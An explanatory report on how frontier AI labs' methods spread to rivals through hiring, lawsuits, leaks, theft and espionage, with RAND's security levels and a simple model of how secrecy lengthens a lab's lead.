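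Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI around the end of 2020, took more unpublished knowledge with them. They included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who are listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and they knew about training software and failed runs that OpenAI had not described. Anthropic still took about three years to match OpenAI's best public model, with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. It had to raise money for compute and build its own software, while OpenAI went on to develop GPT-4. The release dates make Anthropic look somewhat slower than it was, because it had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023.

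### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta is the best available test of what a lab can gain by hiring, because it already had money, chips and a large research staff. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, which reviewers widely considered a failure (Fortune, 2026). That June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in the data company Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of Meta's AI work (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Mark Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rivals. A June 30 memo named eleven hires, most of them from OpenAI, including people who had worked on GPT-4o and the reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

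The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, about nine months later. The table gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis revised the index between the tests, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

| Tested | Meta's model | Score | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52 | Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18; models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher |
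| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | The first Muse Spark scored 43; the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 |
| November 2026 | Muse Wonder | 44 | Muse Spark 1.3 scored 37; the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 |

Meta's models clearly improved soon after the hiring. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) judged that Meta had almost closed the gap in a single release. But part of the jump in score, from 18 for Llama 4 Maverick to 52 for Muse Spark, came from reasoning at length before answering, which Maverick did not do. DeepSeek had published a method for this in January 2025, so Meta could have learned it without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

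Meta's own figures could also mean that it did little more than keep pace with the field. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company reported that it had rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. The two models came out a year apart, and Epoch AI's best guess is that the whole field becomes about ten times as efficient each year. Keeping pace would still be a recovery after Llama 4.

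By July, Muse Spark 1.1 had matched Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). Z.ai had no comparable budget for hiring away American researchers. In November Meta was still well behind the leaders, although the score in the table is not for its strongest model, Muse Wonder Full.

The first Muse Spark did well on reasoning but less well on long agentic tasks, and Meta acknowledged gaps in both agent work and programming. On a test of office work, it scored 1427, compared with 1676 for GPT-5.4. This may be because the new staff had left their old employers in mid-2025, before those labs made much of their progress on agents. If so, a new hire's knowledge of a rival goes out of date within about a year, and a lab has to keep hiring from rivals to stay informed.

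The campaign also caused problems inside Meta. Weiss reports that the repeated reorganizations unsettled staff, and that in March 2026 Meta moved engineers into a new unit where some found the data collection work mind-numbing.

### New labs and the moves of 2026

Senior researchers have also founded their own labs. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies. It built one of the world's largest computing clusters and came close to the frontier with Grok 3 in February 2025. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and released a good small model within five months, but with much less compute Mistral has stayed behind the frontier. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. In November 2026 it released an open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, that scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis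 index. The model performs well for its small size, so the score does not show how far behind the lab is. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, planned from the start to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, so outsiders cannot judge its progress.

Several well-known researchers moved in June 2026. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving Google for Anthropic. Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Vaswani. Barret Zoph, who had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January, left OpenAI again.

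That summer Google's next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that poor morale was contributing to delays (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*). Some attributed the poor morale to a contract with the Pentagon, others to the strain of being behind. Google denied that morale had hurt its models, and said that fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year earlier and that over 90% of people offered an AI job accepted. The delay probably had earlier causes too, since one employee said Google had neglected programming agents while it defended its search business against ChatGPT. By October Google was again close behind the leaders, so the departures evidently did no lasting damage that outsiders could see.

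OpenAI was a joint leader by then, but Shazeer can hardly have been the main reason, because OpenAI was preparing to brief lawmakers on a powerful new model only weeks after he announced the move.

### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce these agreements against ordinary employees since 1872. Many other states enforce them if they are reasonable.

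Some American courts also let an employer block an employee's move if the new job is so similar that the employee is bound to use the old employer's secrets, a theory called inevitable disclosure. California rejects this too. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, explains that in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) a California court refused to adopt the theory because it would in effect create a non-compete agreement. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another court held that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation. A California lab that loses a researcher therefore has to show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used a particular secret.

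British courts enforce non-competes that are no broader than an employer needs to protect its business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had such agreements with some of its staff in Britain. They lasted six months for some researchers working on Gemini and up to a year for senior researchers, and DeepMind kept paying people while they waited. Google said it used them selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, urged researchers not to sign them and said that DeepMind staff regularly contacted him in despair about how to escape.

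Even six months can be a long time in this field. Six other developers released reasoning models in the six months after OpenAI released o1-preview. A researcher who left OpenAI on the day of that release and waited six months to start a new job would have started after all six releases. The wait matters most for methods that the lab has not yet revealed through a product.

### xAI's lawsuits

xAI tried to use trade secret law against both an engineer and the company that wanted to hire him. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegations that Li sold about $7 million of company stock, quit three days later, and admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok models. Li has denied wrongdoing, and is also the subject of a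 federal criminal investigation. A judge temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information. OpenAI withdrew its offer.

In September xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited eight xAI employees as part of a plan to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on February 24, 2026, because it did not identify any misconduct by OpenAI itself. The order against Li had weakened xAI's case because, as Beck Reed Riden point out, OpenAI could hardly have used Li's knowledge if Li never worked there.

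xAI tried again, and focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI had trained Grok 4. On June 15 Lin dismissed this version too, without permission to amend it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that such questions do not imply a request for confidential information. The complaint showed at most that OpenAI had passively received information, which is not misappropriation under the federal law (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

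As of the latest public reports, from July 2026, xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and OpenAI had asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs for suing in bad faith. No final judgment had been reported in xAI's separate suit against Li. Apple also sued OpenAI that month, over hardware secrets. It alleges that an OpenAI executive told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their interviews. If Apple can prove this, it will have the kind of evidence against the employer that xAI lacked.

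Even with better evidence of copying, a lab would have trouble showing that a rival had used a secret in a model. In an earlier self-driving car case, WeRide persuaded a court partly by showing that a competitor had demonstrated its technology only ten weeks after a former WeRide employee left, too soon for the competitor to have developed it independently. That argument is weaker for language models because DeepSeek, which already had a suitable algorithm, previewed R1 about ten weeks after o1-preview.

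These cases give California labs little protection against rivals hiring their researchers. A lab can take legal action against somebody who copies files, but a rival may recruit a whole team and ask its members what they worked on. The threat of a lawsuit could still discourage individual researchers, who can't afford legal costs as easily as a company can.

### What economists have measured

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and usually knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. Processes leaked more slowly than products. Firms learned from employees who changed jobs, but also from suppliers, customers, patents, reverse engineering and informal contact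 between engineers, so the survey does not isolate the effect of staff movement.

Rivals that knew about an innovation still needed time and money to copy it. In an earlier study of 48 innovations, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) found that imitation on average cost about 65% as much as the original development and took about 70% as long.

Later researchers measured movement and non-competes more directly. Almeida and Kogut (1999) traced semiconductor patents and found that knowledge spread between firms within a region when engineers changed jobs. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in California than in computer clusters elsewhere. In other industries, Californians were no more mobile, so state law can't be the whole explanation. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used Michigan's apparently unintended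 switch to enforcing non-competes in 1985 as a natural experiment. Michigan inventors then changed jobs less often than inventors in comparable states, and the effect was stronger for those with narrow specialties. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) estimated that patenting fell by 16 to 19% over the ten years after a state made non-competes easier to enforce by an average amount.

Firms may gain less from hiring a single star than they expect. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found that top financial analysts who changed employers usually performed worse afterwards, often for years. Those who moved with colleagues, or to a firm with better resources, did not show this decline. Meta hired many people at once and gave them a great deal of compute, conditions that these findings suggest are favorable.

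These findings support the general claim that people carry useful knowledge between firms, but the numbers don't apply well to AI. Leading closed labs now release a new model about every 51 days, so they would release seven to eleven models in Mansfield's 12 to 18 months. News can also get out much faster, as it did with OpenAI's Q* project. Patents are a poor measure of what frontier labs learn from one another, because labs keep many methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. Mansfield's imitators also did not typically need hundreds of millions of dollars of computing to repeat a result.

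Mansfield's distinction between products and processes is still useful, because customers can observe what a model does but not how the lab trained it. If processes still stay secret longer than products, training recipes should too, and the people who leave a lab should matter more to rivals who want its recipe.

### What holds knowledge in place

Labs can limit what each employee knows. xAI told the court that only a small group of engineers and executives had access to Grok's code. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. Someone who knows one part of a recipe can't reproduce the rest, though a rival can get around this by hiring people from several teams. Narrow access also slows a lab's own work, because researchers can't learn from experiments they don't know about.

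Pay in shares also discourages people from leaving, because employees usually receive their shares over several years and lose the remainder if they leave. In June 2026 Axios considered the coming share offerings a recruiting advantage for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic went public that November. But once its staff can sell their shares freely, some will be rich enough to leave and start competitors.

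Researchers often move toward the labs that are already ahead. Epoch AI notes that some people have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, which has much less compute, but that many others move to places with more compute, particularly from universities to large companies. The richest labs can pay the most and offer the most compute for experiments. Although Google is also rich, Shazeer and Jumper both left it for the two labs that were then ahead of it. Such moves can widen the leaders' advantage over other labs while narrowing the gaps between the leaders.

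Epoch AI also cites evidence on how much firms in general gain from one another's research. When other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3%. Epoch AI doubts that a benefit of that size, though substantial, could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

Relatively few people move from American labs to Chinese ones. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. A 2025 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 still worked at one. But even a few moves can matter. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of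 TikTok, and Tencent later hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist.

DeepSeek caught up largely without such recruits. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 contributors to DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often a university. To build R1, DeepSeek's researchers relied mainly on their own experiments and on what others had published.

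## Leaks, theft and attempts to prevent them

A lab's secrets can also get out without an employee leaving. In an accidental exposure, staff publish a file by mistake. In an unauthorized disclosure, someone allowed to see the information deliberately passes it to people who aren't. Friends at different labs may also reveal more than they realize when they gossip. In espionage, an insider or outsider takes the information for a competitor or a government.

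What a rival gains depends on what is leaked or stolen. A rival with the weights can run the model but can't see how the lab made it. Source code shows how part of the lab's software works. An algorithmic insight may fit in a sentence, such as "reward the model for correct final answers and ignore the steps".

### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. By mid-March a programmer had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop.

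Hobbyists and small developers gained most from this leak. Meta's large competitors already had models at least as good, and Meta had described the architecture, data sources and main settings in a public paper. No public evidence shows that the leak helped any of them catch up with a rival. Companies could not legally build products on LLaMA, because its license prohibited commercial use. Meta released Llama 2 that July with a license that allowed most commercial uses, so the leak gave the public access to a strong Meta model about four and a half months early.

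Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had released a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Nobody has shown that a rival gained from this either. Neither leak involved a leading closed lab's best model, so they provide little evidence of how much a rival would gain from stealing one.

### Leaked designs and code

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's design lasted about four months. On July 10, 2023, SemiAnalysis published a detailed description without naming its sources. It reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion weights and was a "mixture of experts", a network divided into blocks, only some of which process each token. GPT-4 supposedly had 16 experts and used two at a time. SemiAnalysis also estimated that OpenAI had trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, using about $63 million of compute. OpenAI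 has never confirmed these figures.

If the description was right, competitors learned that this design worked at the largest scale, which could have saved them some expensive tests. Mistral released a model with eight experts, two active at a time, that December, but it did not need the leak, because Google researchers had published the basic design in 2017 and a version with more than a trillion weights in 2021. Anthropic matched GPT-4 eight months after the details appeared, and DeepSeek roughly matched it after ten months. Nobody has shown that either company would have taken longer without the details.

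Anthropic accidentally exposed two secrets in March 2026. One was the existence of Claude Mythos. Anthropic left a draft announcement of the model where outsiders could read it, and *Fortune* reported the model's existence only 12 days before Anthropic announced it, so rivals gained little time from the leak.

On March 31, Anthropic included the readable source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a routine update. Users quickly copied the roughly 512,000 lines and spread them online. Anthropic blamed human error and said the release had not exposed customers' data.

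The leaked code covered the software around the model, including its tools and instructions, but not the weights or the training recipe. Competitors could study how Anthropic managed long programming tasks and see features it had not yet released. But OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own command-line programming agents, so many of the techniques were familiar. There is no public evidence that a rival improved its product because of the leak.

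### Theft and suspected espionage

The clearest proven case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages of confidential documents in 2022 and 2023, while discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another.

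The documents mainly described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. This information could help a company train models more cheaply, but it is not the training recipe for Gemini. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had benefited, because economic espionage requires only that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. There is no public evidence that Ding's company built a competitive model or that a leading Chinese lab used the documents.

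The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders learned of the theft more than a year after it happened, and other thefts may still be secret.

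In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral gained access to some of Anthropic's internal messages. Anthropic had permitted some testing because Cathedral was taking part in a program that rewards researchers for finding flaws. Cathedral said its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic said the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software, then turned to business software from other companies.

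According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached its source code, its weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that it had found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not fully disclosing what it had done. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

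Nothing suggests that a rival lab gained from this incident. Anthropic's assurances covered code and weights, but the messages may still have contained valuable ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called the incident the scariest of the recent hacks and noted that OpenAI also relies mainly on Slack.

A criminal case against former OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan is still open. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports his arrest on October 9. According to the complaint, he hid a recorder in an executive conference room where people often discussed unpublished research and product plans. OpenAI found the device around September 30, about two days after he allegedly installed it. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports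 that prosecutors also say he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox.

Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with intercepting conversations, but not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. They do allege that a Saudi military official paid for the engineer's family to fly to Saudi Arabia, CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports. A judge granted the engineer bail of $1 million on November 24, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

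The lawyer for Alfozan, who is accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they planned to ask a judge on December 3 to return him to custody. So far nobody has shown that any of OpenAI's secrets reached a rival or a government.

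Gossip is even harder to trace. The people at OpenAI and Anthropic who reportedly knew the Chinchilla result early may have heard it from friends or discovered it themselves. Its main lesson was to train smaller models on more data, which someone could explain over lunch without leaving any record.

### Aschenbrenner's warning

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that American labs were barely guarding secrets that would soon be worth more than a 10- or 100-fold larger computing cluster. OpenAI had fired him that April and accused him of leaking information. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers to get feedback, and that it contained nothing sensitive.

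His argument starts from the estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. Everyone could use these advances while labs published them. But the leading labs had stopped publishing and were now making nearly all the important advances, so he expected their secrets to add up to a 10- to 100-fold advantage. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs about threefold. He thought it made little sense for the United States to impose those controls while its labs let secrets of similar value leak.

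He also thought that labs would soon run out of useful internet text, after which more compute alone would no longer produce better models. Labs were developing ways around this, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A country without these methods might fall behind however many chips it had. He therefore thought it more urgent to protect algorithms than weights, since nobody would want GPT-4's weights for long, but labs were already inventing the methods for much more powerful systems.

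According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. But he estimated that only dozens needed the full details of any one breakthrough, so a lab could keep those details secret. Quantitative trading firms manage to keep secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

Aschenbrenner's numbers imply a substantial lead. If compute and efficiency each grow about threefold a year, effective compute grows about tenfold, so a 10-fold advantage would amount to a lead of one year and a 100-fold advantage to two. But secrets that improve efficiency threefold a year would take about two years to produce a 10-fold advantage and four to produce a 100-fold one, even if rivals discovered nothing themselves. If rivals independently progressed at half the leaders' rate, on a logarithmic scale, those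 periods would double. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much rivals can work out without stealing.

He also forecast that within 12 to 24 months American labs would leak key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, to the Chinese government. That period ended in June 2026, and no public evidence confirms such a leak. Ding copied Google's documents before the forecast, and Alfozan's alleged recording came after the period ended and involved a country other than China.

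Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough, and Chinese labs did master it for reasoning in this period. But DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm four months before his forecast, and its R1 paper gave other labs the details. Chinese developers also trained on answers from American models, which did not require a leak.

The forecast is therefore unconfirmed, though hard to call false. Spies try not to be noticed, labs and governments both have reasons to keep quiet about a theft, and Aschenbrenner did not define precisely which breakthroughs would count. His description of poor security has held up better, because Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal messages more than two years after he warned that labs kept secrets on easily hacked business software.

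### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

In 2024, the research organization RAND published a framework for protecting model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended it to techniques and design knowledge. A lab can keep weights on a few secure servers, but knowledge of a method exists in code, documents, messages, slides and people's memories, and the lab has to protect them all.

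Model weights are much easier to keep from leaking than descriptions of methods, because they are so much larger. If each weight takes up one byte, a model with a trillion weights fills a terabyte, and a lab can limit how much data leaves its servers or watch for unusually large transfers. A short description of a method might take up a thousand bytes, a billionth as much, and a person can remember it.

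Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that affect the risk of a method leaking or being stolen: how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where the knowledge is stored, and whether outsiders can recognize it from the product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal in full, but a new prompt format is easy to describe. Customers could see from o1's behavior that it reasoned at length.

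Valuable methods can be easy to steal. The transformer's attention mechanism is simple enough that someone could have revealed it in a casual conversation if Google had kept it secret. A stolen method can also stay useful for longer than stolen weights, because a rival can apply it to several generations of models. But the rival needs compute, data and skilled engineers to use it.

The RAND team consulted 20 experts in AI and security about the threats, mostly through a workshop in May 2025. They rated human routes, such as careless conversation, bribery and former employees, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability. Workshop participants repeatedly ranked human intelligence, which means gathering information through people, as the most important threat.

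These ratings are expert opinions about what attackers could do, not measurements of how often they succeed. The known cases fit the ratings fairly well. Someone with authorized access leaked Mistral's model, Anthropic's staff published Claude Code by mistake, and Ding stole from his own employer. But these cases may not be typical, because a mistake on a public website is much easier to notice than a skilled intelligence operation.

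### RAND's five security levels

Each of RAND's levels describes the protection a lab would need against a particular class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate resources for one operation | Effect on the lab's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Little |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Little |
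| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Noticeable |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Major reorganization |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Major reorganization, probably with government help |

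The first two levels mostly consist of good practices that many frontier labs may already follow. At the third, a lab formally classifies its information, divides its networks and sets up a program to detect insider threats. The RAND team thinks labs could begin this now and still operate like ordinary companies. RAND defines level 5 more weakly than the others, only as protection that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

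From the second level upward, the main principle is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information they need. Secrets are then stored in fewer places, and fewer people know all of any one secret. A lab can choose different levels for different assets. For example, if it thinks its weights are a more likely target than its methods, it can choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the methods. That would suit a lab worried mainly about misuse of its models, but not one that shared Aschenbrenner's priorities.

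The table may underestimate what small groups can now do, because it measures attackers mostly by staff, time and money. The workshop took place more than a year before Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours. If AI agents let a few people do work that used to require a large team, a lab may need a higher level of protection against the same attackers.

### What secrecy costs a lab

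At levels 4 and 5, researchers would work in isolated facilities, be vetted to government standards, and accept limits on their travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt research more than protecting weights does, because they restrict everyday conversation and collaboration rather than access to a few servers. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

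Strict vetting could also exclude many of the people a lab most wants to hire. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that about 38% of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had come from China, slightly more than had come from the United States. American security clearances are generally available only to citizens. A lab that required clearances would lose part of its workforce, and some of those people might join the rivals it was trying to keep secrets from.

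Labs have adopted milder measures. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved much of its proprietary technology to offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked outside connections that staff had not explicitly approved. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models in May 2025, mainly to protect their weights. These controls were meant to stop most criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

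Security measures that slow a lab's research can still protect its lead if they prevent enough leaks. Suppose they slow progress by 10%, a figure Aschenbrenner used as an illustration. After a year, the lab is about 1.2 months behind where it would have been. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a leaked secret that doubles effective compute brings an otherwise equal rival 3.3 months closer. To make up for the slowdown, the measures would need to prevent at least one such leak every two years and nine months. They would need to prevent more if the rival would soon have found the method anyway.

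A lab also has to consider competitors that move faster by accepting less security. Aschenbrenner regarded this as a tragedy of the commons. The United States might benefit if every lab accepted a 10% slowdown to keep its secrets from China, but a lab that did so alone would fall behind its American rivals. He concluded that labs would underinvest in security without government involvement. An agreement among American labs to adopt the same measures could reduce this problem, but would not stop them from falling behind foreign labs if the secrets were easy to rediscover.

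Compartmentalization can make safety problems harder to notice, because staff can't question an experiment they don't know about. It also limits how useful AI tools are inside the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access might reveal restricted information to employees not allowed to see it. A lab can reduce the assistant's access, but then it can help with less of the research.

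Whether the higher security levels are worthwhile depends largely on how long a secret would last without them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give a lab an advantage for only weeks, while others could remain valuable for years. Secure buildings and vetting programs may take years to set up, so a lab can't wait until it makes a major discovery to start on them.

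## Does secrecy lengthen leads? The two arguments tested

Strict security is worthwhile only if keeping secrets would give a lab a lasting lead, and people disagree about whether it would.

Those who expect secrecy to lengthen leads argue that frontier labs now withhold the methods that matter most, and that using these methods is equivalent to having much more compute. They think the methods reach rivals slowly and that labs could slow their spread further. They therefore expect leads to grow, since followers usually have less compute and can't make up the difference in other ways.

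Those who expect gaps to stay short reply that the most important methods, starting with the transformer, are already public. When a lab succeeds with something new, rivals learn where to look. Researchers keep changing jobs, and developers keep training on one another's outputs. A secret also loses its value quickly, because other researchers soon find the same method or a better one.

### Secret methods and shared ones

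OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the architecture, data mix or training settings of their best models. But Meta's paper on Llama 3 and DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1 together explain most of how to train a strong reasoning model. Bostrom considered the extreme case of perfectly closed development, in which every developer has to make all the relevant discoveries itself. A group's chance of winning would then rise more than in proportion to its size. Today's labs are far from that extreme, since they share most of their methods and hide the recent additions.

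Methods that every lab has can't put any lab ahead, so recent additions to them could still decide who leads. But shared methods limit how far ahead a lab can get, because a follower only has to work out what is new.

Buck Shlegeris thinks that relatively little information is common knowledge across the frontier companies but unknown to the public. If so, different labs have different secrets, and each lacks some of what its competitors know. Such secrets could keep all the frontier labs ahead of everyone else without putting any one far ahead of the others. The measured gaps fit this pattern, although differences in compute could also produce it.

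### How fast a secret loses its value

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI and Gundlach et al. both estimate a reduction of close to threefold a year, and Dario Amodei estimates about fourfold. At the threefold rate, a lab that made all of this progress alone and kept it secret for two years would need about a ninth as much compute as its rivals for the same result.

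These rates describe progress across the whole field, including methods anyone can read about, and no lab makes all of that progress alone. But between two labs with the same compute, even a modest secret could decide which is ahead.

MIRI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. At that rate, other developers would match a threefold saving in little more than three months. But the estimate applies to levels that somebody has already reached, so the falling compute requirement helps a follower copy last year's models while the leader moves on to better ones.

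According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a secret can lose its value when a better method replaces it or when somebody else discovers it. No better method has replaced the transformer in nine years. If Google had kept it secret, only a leak or discovery by somebody else could have ended the company's advantage.

If a method's benefits grow with compute, as the transformer's do, it becomes more valuable over time but also harder to keep secret, because rivals can discover it more easily. Forethought gives the mixture-of-experts design as a newer example. One study estimated that this design was worth a factor of 7 in training runs of 10²² operations, and another estimated a factor of 20 in runs of 10²⁰. Both found that the benefit increased with compute.

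### Whether labs can stop methods from escaping

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought labs' secrets were extremely valuable but badly guarded. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that a spy could learn them by going to a party in San Francisco or looking through office windows. If he was right about both, secrecy will lengthen leads only after labs become much more secure.

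Keeping a lab's insights secret would be difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which an attacker could obtain them. To resist the most capable states, a lab might have to house researchers on site. The experts who advised the team mostly accepted that strong protection was necessary and costly, but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost.

A lab can benefit from secrecy without stopping every leak, since a method that leaks after a year is worth more to it than one that leaks after six months. It can also make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, but in California it has little power to stop researchers from joining a competitor.

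But no security measure prevents rivals from working out a method themselves once they know it is possible. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic approach to reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. This is word of mouth, and Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until five months later. If the account is true, a strong rival needed little more than the news that the method worked.

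To lengthen its lead substantially, a lab might therefore have to hide its achievements as well as its methods, and lose the revenue from selling those achievements.

### A simple model of the standing advantage

A simple model combines the speed of discovery with the speed of escape. Suppose that a lab's private discoveries make its training p times as efficient each year, and that each discovery reaches rivals after L years. At any moment, rivals have all the lab's discoveries except those of the last L years, so the lab's standing advantage is

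advantage = pᴸ

If everyone's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, this advantage is worth

lead in months = 12 × L × ln(p) / ln(g)

The table uses p = 3 and g = 12, the values if compute quadrupled and methods became three times as efficient each year. In the last column, only half of the progress in methods is private (on a logarithmic scale), so p is about 1.7.

| Time until a discovery escapes | Advantage | Lead | Lead if half the progress is private |
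|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.3 months | 0.7 months |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.7 months | 1.3 months |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 5.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 10.6 months | 5.3 months |

When a lab stops publishing, L rises from almost nothing to perhaps six months or a year. The lab's lead grows for that long and then levels off, because old secrets then leak as fast as the lab makes new discoveries. The lead grows further only if the lab makes more discoveries of its own or keeps them secret for longer. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since secrecy could make leads longer than under open publication without making them grow year after year.

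The lead is also shorter than the time a discovery stays secret. A year of secrecy gives a lead of only 5.3 months, because rivals add compute in the meantime. If nobody's compute grew, g would equal p, and the lead would be the full year.

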